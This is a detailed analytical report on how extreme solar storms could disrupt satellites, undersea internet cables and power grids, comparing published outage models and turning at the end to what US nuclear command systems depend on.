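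Protons also knock atoms out of place in the crystals of solar panels, which permanently reduces the power they produce. One large particle storm can cause as much wear as years of normal operation. Designers allow for some loss, so the damage usually just shortens a satellite's working life. This affects the cost of replacing a fleet more than leaders' ability to communicate in the week of the storm.

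### How thicker air spoils the satellite catalogue

In low orbit, the main problem is drag. Parker and Linares (2024) explain in *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm* that a storm strengthens electric currents in the upper atmosphere, especially near the auroral zones. Charged particles in those currents collide with neutral gas and heat it, and the gas expands upwards. At a fixed height, the air can become more than ten times as dense. Drag on a satellite rises in direct proportion to this density. For May 2024, a standard model of the atmosphere gave density increases of up to six times at 400 km.

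One Earth-observation satellite, Kanopus-V 3, had been sinking by about 38 metres a day before the storm. During the storm it sank by 180. The extra 142 metres sounds trivial, but a lower satellite completes each orbit sooner and gets ahead of its predicted position. For every metre of height it loses, it gains about 9.4 metres (3π) per orbit. If the extra loss builds up steadily over a day, the satellite is on average 71 metres too low for about 15 orbits:

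9.4 × 71 × 15 ≈ 10,000 metres

So after one day it is about 10 km from its forecast position. The error grows with the square of the time, reaching about 40 km after two days.

Tracking organisations measure each object's orbit only from time to time and calculate its position in between, so the catalogue's accuracy depends on the drag forecast. In May 2024 that forecast was poor. Parker and Linares compared NOAA's predictions with the ap index, a measure of magnetic disturbance that goes up to 400. Even same-day forecasts were 100 to 300 too low for the start of the storm and far too high once most of it had passed. This is probably because such forecasts rely heavily on the assumption that conditions will stay much the same.

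On a quiet day, about 300 of the nearly 10,000 working satellites in low orbit were changing height. After the storm hit, nearly half of all working satellites in low orbit manoeuvred. Most of these were SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which correct their orbits automatically. Controllers normally check for possible collisions seven days ahead, and the manoeuvres made many of their calculations obsolete. Parker and Linares conclude that identifying potential collisions was very difficult or impossible during the storm and for some days afterwards.

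During earlier storms in 1989 and 2003, when low orbit was far less crowded, the North American military command that tracks satellites also lost many of them for several days. Parker and Linares are concerned with collisions, but with thousands of objects away from their catalogued positions, analysts would also find it harder to notice a hostile approach, or to rule one out when a satellite stopped working.

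### What the Starlink losses show

The clearest case of a storm destroying satellites occurred during a minor to moderate storm in February 2022. On 3 February, SpaceX launched 49 Starlink satellites into an initial orbit that came within about 210 km of the ground. The company reported drag up to 50% higher than on earlier launches. Controllers turned the satellites edge-on to the air, but 38 failed to climb and burned up within days.

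The storm of May 2024 was much stronger, yet most working satellites came through it relatively unaffected, largely because they orbited higher. Ashruf, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Loss of 12 Starlink Satellites Due to Intense Space Weather Activity*, found that 58 objects of all kinds re-entered the atmosphere from 8 to 15 May, compared with 30 in the first week of the month. Twelve were Starlink satellites that had been orbiting at 300 to 400 km, while those above 500 km stayed in orbit.

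The storm alone probably did not bring those twelve satellites down. Ten of them had begun to sink faster around 25 April, more than two weeks before it. Ashruf and colleagues attribute this to a rise in the Sun's extreme ultraviolet light, which also heats the upper atmosphere. But their model shows air density at the relevant heights rising by only 11 to 19% and then dropping sharply. Most of the ten went from losing less than 0.2 km of height a day to losing more than 5 km a day, and they kept sinking at that rate after the density fell. More likely, the satellites had stopped using thrusters to hold their height, or SpaceX was already bringing them down. The storm would then have hastened re-entries that were going to happen anyway.

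A larger sample gives better evidence that storms speed up re-entry. *Tracking Reentries of Starlink Satellites During the Rising Phase of Solar Cycle 25* (2025) followed 523 Starlink satellites that came down between 2020 and 2024 and found that they fell faster when geomagnetic activity was higher. None of this suggests that a storm would bring down a whole satellite network. Satellites in very low orbits and satellites that can no longer use their thrusters are at greatest risk. Storms also bring down debris, which helps keep low orbit usable.

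### The case for an internet collapse

Undersea cables carry data as light through glass fibres, which induced currents do not affect. But the light fades with distance, so a long cable needs repeaters to amplify it every 50 to 150 km, and one failed repeater can disable the whole cable. A copper conductor inside the cable powers the repeaters with a steady current of about one ampere. Abdu Jyothi (2021) argued in *Solar Superstorms* that this conductor could make the internet vulnerable to a severe storm. Storms can induce currents of 100 to 130 amperes in long conductors on the ground, about a hundred times what a repeater is designed for.

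Nobody had data on how often repeaters would fail, so Abdu Jyothi assumed a range of failure rates and used a map of the world's cables to calculate the effect. If each repeater fails independently with probability p, a cable with n repeaters survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% failure rate, a 9,000 km cable with 60 repeaters would survive about 55% of the time. Across the whole network, with repeaters every 150 km, the same rate disabled 15% of undersea cables in the calculation.

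Two further scenarios assume higher failure rates for cables that reach high latitudes, where geomagnetic disturbances are stronger. In the severe scenario, every repeater failed on cables reaching beyond 60 degrees latitude, a tenth failed on those reaching 40 to 60 degrees, and a hundredth failed on the rest. This disabled 43% of undersea cables and cut every link between the United States and Europe, but Singapore kept several of its connections. In the milder scenario, with failure rates ten times lower, about 10% of cables failed.

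The failure rates behind these results are assumed, so the results show which parts of the network would suffer most if repeaters were fragile, but not whether they are. The assumption that repeaters fail independently is also questionable, because all the repeaters on a stretch of cable carry the same current and would tend to survive or fail together.

The comparison with 100 amperes looks doubtful too. An electric field of E volts per kilometre drives a current of roughly E/r amperes through a conductor whose resistance is r ohms per kilometre. Abdu Jyothi gives the cable's resistance as about 0.8 ohms per kilometre, so 100 amperes would require 80 volts per kilometre. *Transatlantic Earth Potential Variations During the March 1989 Magnetic Storms* (1989) reports that the voltage across the TAT-8 cable between North America and Europe swung by up to 700 volts in the March 1989 storm, or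 about 0.12 volts per kilometre, which would drive about 0.15 amperes. Currents of 100 amperes occur in power grids, whose thick lines have far less resistance.

Abdu Jyothi also notes that some cables are earthed in the sea at several points along their length. This does not change the estimate much, because a shorter section has less voltage and less resistance. A short section in shallow water could still face a field well above average.

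### What measurements on working cables found

Power equipment at each end of a cable raises or lowers its voltage to keep the current constant. A storm becomes a serious problem when the equipment cannot add enough voltage to do this. In *Solar storms and submarine internet cables*, Castellanos, Conroy and colleagues (2022) measured how close ordinary storms come to that point. All five researchers worked for Google, which has its own undersea cables and so had voltage records that operators rarely release.

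Castellanos and colleagues compared a month of records from each of four ocean-crossing cables, covering only small storms, with readings from magnetic observatories near the landing stations. In the strongest example, the voltage rose by 10 volts at each end of a 10,500 km cable between Los Angeles and Valparaíso. Across all the events, the added voltage rose almost in proportion to the rapid fluctuations of the magnetic field. They then assumed that the 1859 storm disturbed the field two to three times as much as the 1989 storm, and estimated an increase of just under 1,000 volts. Each power unit on the Atlantic cable they used as an example normally supplies 5,226 volts and can supply 12,000, leaving more than 6,000 volts in reserve.

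They conclude that even a storm ten times stronger would only make the equipment shut down until staff restarted it. Repeaters also contain diodes, typically rated for about 700 amperes, that divert excess current away from the amplifiers.

The extrapolation from 10 volts to 1,000 is the weak point. Only one large storm, in 1989, supports it. For that storm the analysis uses an increase of 300 volts above normal, which fits the trend from the smaller storms to within the statistical uncertainty. Multiplying the full 700-volt swing by two to three instead gives 1,400 to 2,100 volts, still well within the reserve.

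However, the reserve depends on both power units working. If one fails, the other has to supply all 10,452 volts, which leaves about 1,550 in reserve. That covers the estimate of 1,000 volts but not the top of the higher range. A storm could cause such a failure if it also blacked out one landing station and the station's backup power failed, although the likely result would still be a shutdown rather than burnt-out repeaters.

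### Whether the reassurance holds for every route

Abdu Jyothi and Castellanos and colleagues disagree about the effect of seawater. Abdu Jyothi argues that the sea increases the danger because it conducts electricity well. More current does flow through the sea than through rock, but most of it stays in the water, and the water weakens the electric field that reaches a cable on the deep seabed. Mecozzi (2022), in *Effects of geomagnetic field perturbations on the power supply of transoceanic fiber optic cables*, derived the size of this effect. For magnetic changes that last between about six minutes and a day,

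ΔV = −L·ΔB / (μ₀·σ·H)

where ΔV is the change in supply voltage, L the length of the cable, ΔB the change in the magnetic field across it, μ₀ the magnetic constant, σ the conductivity of the water and H its depth. Deeper water means less voltage. In an ocean 4 km deep, a change of 1,000 nT along a 6,300 km cable gives about 420 volts. The sign depends on which way the current flows, so a storm that weakens Earth's field makes some cables need more voltage and others less. Planners could use this to choose the safer direction.

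In Mecozzi's formula, voltage is proportional to cable length, but Castellanos and colleagues found no link with length and concluded that nearly all the voltage arises near the coast. *Validating SCUBAS Predictions of Geomagnetically Induced Voltage in Submarine Cables Using Legacy Superstorm Observations* (Chakraborty, Hartinger and colleagues, 2026) found that both the seabed and the coasts contribute. The paper's model divides a cable's route into sections by depth, calculates the electric field in each from magnetic records, and adds the difference in ground voltage between the two ends. The team tested it against old measurements from two Atlantic cables. It scored about 0.85 overall, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

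The evidence does not fully support the claim that cables are safe whatever their route. In February 1958, the voltage on TAT-1, the older of the two cables, which carried telephone calls between Newfoundland and Scotland, reached about 2,700 volts, and callers heard loud squawks alternating with faint whispers. That is nearly four times the largest swing on TAT-8 in 1989, although the 1958 storm was weaker by Dst. TAT-1 ran further north and through shallower water. If a larger storm doubled the 1958 voltage on a similar route, it would reach 5,400 volts, close to the whole reserve on Google's example cable.

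The model still needs testing on modern cables. In a conference poster, Chakraborty, Boteler and colleagues (2026) applied it to the Australia–Japan Cable for two storms in 2024 and found large differences between sections of the cable. They describe the vulnerability of modern cables to extreme storms as "insufficiently quantified".

Mass destruction of repeaters looks unlikely. A temporary shutdown of some northern cables is more plausible, but loss of electricity on land is a greater threat than either, as Castellanos and colleagues also conclude. Most routers draw their power from regional grids (Abdu Jyothi, 2023, *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience*). If repeaters did burn out, recovery would be slow, because repairing a single break takes days to weeks and building a new cable takes two to three years.

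### How quickly each service returns

The table gives typical times, with onset measured from the eruption on the Sun. If a CME takes four days to arrive, every effect of the geomagnetic storm starts correspondingly later.

| Service affected | Onset | Usual duration | Does normal function return unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and navigation receivers, from radio bursts | From about 8 minutes | Minutes to hours | Yes |
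| HF radio on the sunlit side | About 8 minutes | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| HF radio near the poles | Tens of minutes to hours | Hours to days | Yes |
| HF radio over wide areas, from changes in the upper ionosphere | 1 to 4 days | 1 to 2 days | Yes |
| Satellite navigation and some satellite links, from delays and scintillation | 1 to 4 days | Hours to days, often with breaks | Yes |
| Satellite electronics, from single-event upsets | Tens of minutes to hours | Until correction or restart | Often, but some need a command from the ground |
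| Satellite electronics, from charging | 1 to 4 days, or several days later for internal charging | Brief fault or permanent loss | Not if parts burn out |
| Solar panels | Tens of minutes to hours | Permanent | No |
| Catalogue of tracked objects | 1 to 4 days | Several days | No, trackers must measure the orbits again |
| Satellites in very low orbits | 1 to 4 days | Permanent if they re-enter | No |
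| Undersea data cables | 1 to 4 days | Probably no outage on most routes; otherwise until restart, or weeks to years if repeaters fail | No, staff must restart or repair them |

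## How a storm could black out a power grid, and for how long

Satellite ground stations, cable landing stations and radio transmitters all run on electricity, so a long blackout could disable equipment that the storm itself had not damaged. A geomagnetic storm can black out a grid either by causing a voltage collapse, which shuts the grid down within minutes but leaves most of the equipment intact, or by overheating large transformers, which may take months to replace. Estimates of how many people in the United States would lose power range from a few million to 130 million, largely because researchers disagree about how many transformers a severe storm would ruin.

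### From a magnetic disturbance to a current in the grid

During a storm, electric currents high above the ground strengthen and move, and the magnetic field below them changes. A changing magnetic field produces an electric field, so the storm creates a geoelectric field in the ground. Engineers split the magnetic record into oscillations of different frequencies and calculate the electric field for each:

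E(ω) = Z(ω)·B(ω) / μ₀

Here ω is the angular frequency, B the magnetic disturbance at that frequency, μ₀ the magnetic constant and Z the impedance of the ground, which geophysicists measure in field surveys. Summing over all frequencies gives the electric field over time.

The electric field depends strongly on the type of rock, so two regions can have very different fields in the same storm. For uniform ground with resistivity ρ, the size of Z is √(ωμ₀ρ). A magnetic oscillation of 500 nT that repeats every two minutes produces about 3.2 V/km over resistive rock of 1,000 ohm-metres, but only 0.32 V/km over ground of 10 ohm-metres.

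High-voltage lines connect to the ground through the transformers at their ends, so the line, the transformers and the earth form a circuit. The geoelectric field acts like a battery in this circuit and drives a geomagnetically induced current (GIC) through it. For example, a field of 5 V/km pointing along a 150 km line produces 5 × 150 = 750 V, while a field at right angles to the line produces no voltage. If the circuit has a total resistance of 5 ohms, the 750 V drives a current of 750 / 5 = 150 A. The line has three sets of conductors, called phases, which share the current equally, so each carries 50 A.

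An extra 750 V is small on a line that operates at hundreds of thousands of volts, but it varies over tens of seconds to minutes, whereas the grid's own current completes 50 or 60 cycles every second. The stray current it drives is therefore nearly direct current, which the grid's transformers are not designed to carry.

Five ohms is a reasonable figure for a line near the lower end of the high-voltage range. Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, assume a resistance of 0.08 ohms per kilometre in each phase of a 161 kV line, but only 0.01 in a 765 kV line. The same field can therefore drive several times as much current through the largest lines, which also carry bulk power over long distances.

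### What the current does to a transformer

A transformer passes power from one coil to another through a magnetic field in a steel core. The field points one way and then the other in each cycle, and designers make the core just large enough to carry it. GIC adds a steady field in one direction. During the half of each cycle when the two fields point the same way, their total is more than the steel can carry. This is called half-cycle saturation, and it makes the coil draw a sharp pulse of extra current.

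Some of the magnetic field leaks out of the saturated core and heats nearby metal parts. The pulses also distort the grid's smooth wave of current by adding harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the normal frequency. Harmonics can trigger protective relays as a fault would, disconnecting equipment that is working properly.

The saturated transformer also draws far more reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth as magnetic fields build up and die away. It does no useful work, but voltage sags if there is too little of it nearby. In *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid*, Kappenman (2010) used simulations for Oak Ridge National Laboratory to estimate that the March 1989 storm raised reactive demand across the United States by about 8,000 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). The strongest scenario raised it by more than 100,000 MVAr.

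### Voltage collapse and overheating

A voltage collapse begins when demand for reactive power rises and harmonics cause the devices that supply it to disconnect. Voltage falls, more equipment trips, and the failures spread. Operators normally run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any one component, and after a loss they have 10 to 30 minutes to prepare for the next. But a storm can disable many components at once over a large area.

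NERC, which sets and enforces grid standards in North America, estimates in its *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* that recovery from such a collapse would take hours to days. In Québec in 1989, operators restored 83% of power within nine hours, according to GiveWell's *Geomagnetic Storms*. Recovery from a larger blackout could take longer, because most power stations need outside electricity to restart, and neighbouring grids might have none to supply. Later surges in the same storm could also interrupt recovery.

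Overheating is slower. Rivers calculated the temperature of a vulnerable metal part inside a transformer as

T(t) = T_oil + T*·(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where T_oil is the oil temperature, taken as 90°C, T* is the rise that a given GIC would eventually cause, and τ is the time the part needs to complete about 63% of that rise. The assumed limit is 180°C for transformers up to 25 years old, 160°C for those aged 25 to 40 and 140°C for older ones. A current with a T* of 80°C would bring the part to about 141°C after one interval of τ, already too hot for the oldest transformers, and eventually to 170°C, which the newest could still tolerate. A short spike can therefore be harmless when a weaker but longer current is not.

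Heat also ages the insulation, so a transformer may survive the storm and fail later. Moving and installing an available spare takes a few weeks to months, according to Lloyd's *Solar storm Risk to the north American electric grid* (2013). A new unit takes 5 to 12 months from an American supplier and 6 to 16 months from abroad.

A voltage collapse should stop this kind of heating, because a transformer cut off from its alternating supply no longer saturates in every cycle. A grid that collapses early may therefore lose fewer transformers than one that operators keep running through hours of strong GIC.

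### Could a storm destroy hundreds of transformers?

The most alarming estimates come from Kappenman's work. The scenarios start from how fast the magnetic field changes, in nT per minute. Changes of more than 2,000 nT per minute had occurred somewhere at relevant latitudes about once a decade. Such disturbances cover about a third of the globe from east to west, so Kappenman gave each one a one-in-three chance of falling over North America and estimated that one would occur there roughly every 30 years.

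The 1-in-100-year scenario doubles the disturbance to 4,800 nT per minute over the eastern United States. This figure depends heavily on measurements from a single communications line in Sweden. In July 1982, the electric field along the line was 9.1 V/km while a nearby observatory recorded a change of about 2,700 nT per minute. Reports from May 1921 put the field on the same line at about 20 V/km. Kappenman inferred from this a disturbance of around 5,000 nT per minute, but no magnetic records from the region survive to check his estimate.

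In this scenario, the grid collapses over much of the country and more than 70% of electrical service is lost. Kappenman warned that recovery could take months in many areas because of damaged transformers. To estimate the damage, the study used as a benchmark a transformer that failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in 1989. Its exposure was estimated at 950 ampere-minutes, equivalent to 50 A for 19 minutes. In a simulation of the milder 1-in-30-year storm, about 216 large transformers reached or exceeded that level.

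The failure of one transformer at Salem is weak evidence of how hundreds of others would fare. NERC attributes it to high currents circulating in particular connections of the transformer's low-voltage windings, and other designs may not have this weakness. Kappenman also acknowledged that the forecast of a grid collapse was more certain than the forecast of permanent damage.

A more widely circulated worst case was even more extreme, with over 300 transformers destroyed, 130 million people without power for several years and losses of $1–2 trillion. The US Department of Homeland Security asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, whether this was plausible. *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* (Oughton, 2021) recounts that JASON was not convinced in its 2011 review. Kappenman's data and algorithms were proprietary, so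 the reviewers could not examine them, and the damage estimates were extrapolated from small samples. Grids in Québec and Finland had also carried high GIC without catastrophic damage.

NERC's task force also rejected the idea that a severe storm would destroy large numbers of transformers. It expected voltage collapse instead, with damage mainly to certain older designs and to transformers near the end of their lives. Its view calls for some caution because the industry that would have to pay for better protection led the task force, but JASON had no such stake and reached a similar view. *Relaxation Based Modeling of GMD Induced Cascading Failures in PowerModelsGMD.jl* (Mate, Barnes and colleagues, 2021) also treats cascading failures as the greater danger, and describes overheating damage as sparse and preventable with relays that monitor direct current in transformers.

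Experts broadly agree that a severe storm could cause a large voltage collapse. The evidence that it could destroy large numbers of transformers is much weaker. Experience cannot rule this out, however, because no modern grid has been through a storm as strong as the one in 1859.

### Three models of overheating

Lloyd's and the research firm AER simulated a storm like that of 1859, which they expected about once every 150 years. They used commercial data on the grid to calculate the geomagnetically induced current (GIC) in each large transformer, and then the transformer's temperature. They assumed that a county would probably lose power if most of the transformers serving it failed. They estimated that 20 to 40 million Americans would be at risk of an outage lasting from 16 days to one or two years.

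In this model, the location of the damage matters more than the total. Lloyd's found that losing 10 to 20 transformers could cause a long outage if they served the same densely populated area. The corridor from Washington to New York was at the highest risk. But the ages and designs of the transformers were largely assumptions, and the simulation excluded voltage collapse.

Rivers modeled a much rarer storm, a 1-in-10,000-year event, and found a smaller outage. In the model, 1% of people lost power for months to years, which came to 7.4 million in Europe and 4.1 million in North America. The model started with 37 years of magnetic readings from Fresno, California, adjusted them for the latitude and rock type of other places, and used a crowd-sourced map of the grid to calculate the currents in it. It counted an area as losing power if more than a third of its transformers overheated, because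 it is common to buy one spare for each bank of three single-phase transformers.

The paper did not pass peer review in this form, and Rivers published the reviewers' main criticisms with it. The ground data made the electric fields too smooth, so predictions for particular regions could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Thirty-seven years of readings provide little data for estimating a storm expected once in 10,000 years. The model also assumed that ground resistance was the same everywhere, that grids had similar characteristics worldwide and that the electric field always ran east to west, and it did not analyse uncertainty rigorously. Rivers accepted that corrections would change the results, especially for individual regions, but lacked the money to make them. The 1% figure is therefore better read as a rough first attempt than as an upper limit.

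The 2024 model by Oughton and colleagues, published in *AGU Advances* in 2026, has much better ground data, though only for the United States. Earlier economic assessments often stayed within a single discipline (Sidder, 2026, *The Economic Costs of Solar Storms*), but this model links the physics of the storm to the engineering of the grid and then to the economy.

Oughton and colleagues used storm records from 1985 to 2024 and ground surveys across the country to estimate extreme electric fields at each survey site. They calculated the resulting currents in a network of 10,464 substations and 16,256 lines. Because the details of real transformers are mostly confidential, they ran 2,000 simulations with different plausible transformer types and resistances. The chance that a transformer fails follows the curve

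P = Φ[ln(I/75) / β]

where I is the effective GIC in amperes per phase, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and β, between 0.25 and 0.50, sets how sharply the risk rises. At a middle value of β, a new transformer carrying the 50 A of the earlier example would have about a 14% chance of failure. At 75 A the chance is 50%, and at 100 A it is about 78%. Older transformers fail at lower currents.

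In the model, a 250-year storm cuts power to about 5.7 million people and 150,000 businesses, at a cost of $2.04 billion a day. A 100-year storm cuts power to 4.1 million people and costs $1.45 billion a day. The model leaves out voltage collapse, cascading failures, damage to other infrastructure and the cost of repairs. It also does not estimate how long the outage would last, so calculating the total loss requires assuming a duration.

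Oughton and colleagues call their results generally a lower bound. This is reasonable given what the model omits, but some of their choices push the estimate upwards. The model assumes that every site experiences its worst field at the same moment, which would not happen in a real storm. It also assumes that half of transformers fail at 75 A, but that figure comes from the US standard TPL-007, where it is the level at which a utility must check a transformer for overheating. Finally, the model counts a transformer as failed when relays disconnect it while it is still healthy, which operators could often fix quickly.

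The currents are also uncertain. For the storm of May 2024, the correlation between simulated and measured GIC at sites of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, ranged from 0.02 to 0.70 in absolute value. At the worst site, the simulation was far less accurate than predicting the average current throughout the storm. The stated 95% range of $1.86 to $2.22 billion a day covers only uncertainty in the model's inputs, so it is much too narrow for a real storm.

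### Why the estimates differ so much

The table compares the main studies. It includes an earlier study by Oughton and others (2017), which assumed four possible blackout zones and calculated only the economic effects.

| Study | Storm | Cause of the outage | Size of the outage | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappenman | 1 in 100 years | Voltage collapse | Over 70% of US service | Months in many areas if equipment is damaged |
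| NERC | Severe storm | Mainly voltage collapse | No estimate | Hours to days |
| Lloyd's | 1859 level, about 1 in 150 years | Overheated transformers | 20–40 million people in the US | 16 days to 1–2 years |
| Oughton and others, 2017 | Four scenarios | Assumed | 8–66% of the US population | One day |
| Rivers | 1 in 10,000 years | Overheated transformers | 7.4 million people in Europe, 4.1 million in North America | Months to years |
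| Oughton and colleagues | 1 in 250 years | Transformer failure or false disconnection | 5.7 million people in the US | Not modelled |

Some of these results are compatible, because a single storm could collapse most of the US grid for a day and leave a few million people without power for much longer. Kappenman's figure of 70% is for the first kind of outage, and Oughton and colleagues' figure of 5.7 million is closer to the second.

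Models of transformer overheating conflict. Rivers estimates that 4.1 million people would be affected by a 1-in-10,000-year storm across North America, while Oughton and colleagues reach the same figure for a 100-year storm in the United States alone. Part of the gap arises because Rivers counts only areas where the damage exceeds the supply of spare transformers. The rest comes from differences in the electric fields, the grid data and the point at which a transformer is assumed to fail. These choices evidently affect the estimates more than a hundredfold difference in the storm's rarity.

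Estimates of the cost also differ. Lloyd's multiplied the electricity that customers would go without by a standard cost for interruptions, assuming that the loss grew in proportion to time. This gave a total of $0.6–2.6 trillion, or about $30 billion a day according to Oughton. Spread over 20 to 40 million people, that is $750 to $1,500 per person per day, at a time when the average American produced about $150 of goods and services a day. The estimate by Oughton and colleagues works out at about $360 per person per day. The North American blackout of August 2003, which was not caused by a solar storm, affected 50 million people and cost $4–10 billion, or $80 to $200 per person for the whole event. The Lloyd's total looks too high, although a long outage could cost more per day as reserves run out.

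The 2017 study used an input–output model, which tracks how a loss in one industry reduces sales and supplies in others. It estimated US losses at $6.2–41.5 billion a day, with only about half of the total cost falling inside the blackout zone. Oughton's 2021 review lists a lower range for the same study, $4.4–35.4 billion. In both ranges, the estimate depends mainly on the assumed size of the blackout.

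A 2014 global study by Schulte in den Bäumen and others estimated that a storm like the one in 1989 would cause a loss of $3.4 trillion over a year, or 5.6% of the world economy. That estimate depends on assuming a complete and lasting grid shutdown in the affected countries, whereas the actual 1989 storm blacked out most of one Canadian province for hours.

Smaller storms also cost money, and researchers can estimate how much from records of real failures. *The impact of geomagnetic storms on the US electric power grid* attributes about 4% of the grid disturbances reported to the US government from 1992 to 2010 to geomagnetic activity, and suggests an average cost of over $3 billion a year. By comparison, a storm expected once every 250 years that cost $2.04 billion a day for a month would average about $0.25 billion a year. Researchers cannot tell from these statistics which failures a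 storm caused, and can learn little from them about the chance of a long blackout.

### What operators can do during a storm

Operators can reduce the risk of collapse by bringing extra sources of reactive power into service and by lowering the load on vulnerable equipment. They can start some of this a day or more ahead, but more disruptive steps, such as cutting off some customers, may have to wait until the storm's strength becomes clearer in the last hour before it arrives. Sensors that measure GIC in transformers can confirm where the danger is greatest.

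The federal energy regulator was already considering the first US standard on such procedures, EOP-010-1, in January 2014, according to Power Magazine's *FERC Seeks Comments on Proposed Geomagnetic Disturbance Standard*. Written procedures are cheap, but they depend on operators knowing how their grid will respond. NERC warned in 2012 that good simulation tools and monitoring were not widely available and that existing procedures might not be enough for a large storm.

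During the severe solar storm of May 2024, New Zealand's grid operator, Transpower, declared a grid emergency and switched off some transmission lines in the South Island as a precaution. Customers kept their power. Switching off a line removes a path for GIC, but it also forces power onto the remaining lines and leaves fewer alternatives if one of them fails. This shows that a national operator can accept that trade-off during a severe storm. It is weaker evidence about a storm like that of 1859, which might require operators to switch off more lines than the grid can spare.

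The US model by Oughton and colleagues does not include such switching because the necessary information is not public, so its estimate may be too high where operators have a tested plan.

Once failures start to spread, people are usually too slow to intervene. Mate and colleagues describe how trouble on a single German line in 2006 split most of the European grid into separate parts within 28 seconds. Automatic systems can limit the blackout by deliberately disconnecting some customers or dividing the grid into self-sufficient islands before it all fails, as long as harmonics do not disrupt those systems too.

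### Current blockers, spares and the TPL-007 standard

A blocking device is usually a capacitor in the connection between a transformer and the ground. It lets alternating current through but stops direct current. Lloyd's put the price at about $100,000 each, or $100 million for the 1,000 most vulnerable US transformers.

A rough calculation suggests that blockers would be worth the money. The chance of at least one 250-year storm in 40 years is 1 − 0.996⁴⁰, or about 15%. If blockers prevented one day of the losses that Oughton and colleagues estimate, the expected saving would be 0.15 × $2.04 billion, or about $300 million. This assumes that the devices work perfectly, last for 40 years and cost nothing to install or maintain. The expected saving would be much larger if they prevented a longer outage.

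Blockers need further study before they go on every transformer, because stopping the current at one substation can send more of it through others, as tests by Oughton and colleagues on a small model grid illustrate. In an autotransformer, whose high- and low-voltage sides share part of a winding, GIC can also pass from one line to the next without going through the ground connection. For autotransformers, Lloyd's recommends putting capacitors in the lines themselves. The Canadian government invested $1.2 billion in strengthening Québec's grid after 1989, so comprehensive protection may cost much more than the blockers alone.

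Spare transformers can shorten an outage from many months to weeks, though they don't prevent a collapse. A spare has to match the voltage and design of the unit it replaces and be close enough to move, which is difficult for such a large machine. Kappenman found that designs in the area from New England to Pennsylvania varied so much that sharing spares was largely unworkable. Standard designs would help, but utilities could introduce them only gradually as they replace old equipment.

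TPL-007, which covers planning before a storm, requires large US utilities to calculate how their grids would cope with a benchmark 1-in-100-year storm, check transformers that would carry 75 A or more per phase, and fix weaknesses that could lead to a voltage collapse. This should reveal the most vulnerable places, but the standard does not require blockers on every transformer, and a grid that passes could still fail in a stronger storm.

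The benchmark is also milder than some of the scenarios above. It starts with a field of 8 V/km and adjusts it for the local rock and for magnetic latitude λ, using the factor

α = 0.001·e^(0.115λ)

The latitude scaling factor is about 1 at 60 degrees, 0.31 at 50 degrees and 0.18 at 45 degrees. Kappenman, by contrast, put the 100-year storm at full strength at 45 to 50 degrees, over the densest part of the US grid. Oughton and colleagues estimate peak electric fields of about 25 V/km in a 100-year storm, and isolated peaks of about 12 V/km in May 2024.

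These figures are not directly comparable, because the benchmark is an average over a wide area while the peaks occur at single sites. Voltage collapse depends more on the wide-area average, but a local peak can still overheat a transformer. The more important question is probably how far south the strongest disturbance can reach. If Kappenman's placement were realistic, the standard would greatly understate the threat to the most populated areas.

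### What fails next in a long outage

During a blackout of a few hours, essential services rely mostly on batteries. Mobile phone masts often have enough battery power for several hours, and telephone exchanges, data centres and hospitals usually have generators as well as batteries. After a day or two, keeping those generators running depends on getting more fuel.

Fuel supplies in turn depend on electricity. Pipelines, depots and filling stations need it for their pumps, so fuel in storage tanks may be hard to get out. Delivery drivers need working phones and passable roads, and their companies need to know which customers are about to run out. Generators also break down when they run for weeks without maintenance. Fuel shortages would also affect backup power at government command sites, though these may have larger reserves and priority for deliveries.

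Raised tanks can keep water flowing for a while after the power fails, but electric pumps have to refill them. Lloyd's warns that a halt in pumping would quickly affect water, fuel, sewage and flood defences. Without enough water pressure, hospitals lose sanitation and firefighters lose their supply, and untreated sewage can contaminate the remaining water. A city may therefore become hard to live in before its food runs out.

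These failures can also delay the return of power. Engineers need telephones or radio to coordinate a restart, crews need fuel to reach damaged substations, and many power stations need water for cooling. Rivers adds that a small loss of electricity could cause a much larger loss of industrial output, because a factory may stop for lack of a single part. None of the outage models in the table simulates these feedback loops, so the evidence for them comes from known dependencies rather than calculated probabilities.

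The area of a blackout matters as much as its length. If 5.7 million Americans, or about 1.7% of the population, lost power for months, the rest of the country could send generators, fuel and drinking water, and many people could move. A collapse across most of the country would leave few places able to help, but operators could probably restore much of the grid within days. The most dangerous blackout would be both very wide and very long. That would require either mass damage to transformers, for which the evidence is weak, or repeated failures to restart the grid until batteries and generator fuel run out.

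## What command systems depend on

A solar storm threatens command only if it affects the systems that leaders use. The United States has published more about its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than any other state, so it is the best case to examine for weak points. Its most important nuclear communication links have their own power and are designed to work during a nuclear war. Ordinary military bases, commercial networks and civil governments have much less protection.

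### The parts of the American nuclear system

The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250 ground, air and space systems in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific* (Hayes, 2021) gives earlier counts ranging from 107 in 2017 to more than 200 in 2020. In 2019 a senior commander in charge of these systems expressed confidence that they would work, but added, "I just don't know how and why it works." Outsiders are unlikely to predict exactly how the systems would fail.

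Infrared satellites give the first warning of a missile, within minutes of liftoff, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it in flight. The data goes to NORAD, the US–Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The president and senior officials can confer through a command centre in the Pentagon, and their orders go to submarines, bombers and missile silos.

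Aircraft back up the ground centres. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, can serve as a command post for the president, while the smaller E-6B relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles. The Navy also reaches submerged submarines by very-low-frequency (VLF) radio, whose long waves penetrate some way into seawater. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes about ten fixed transmitters around the world that broadcast continuously to the submarines.

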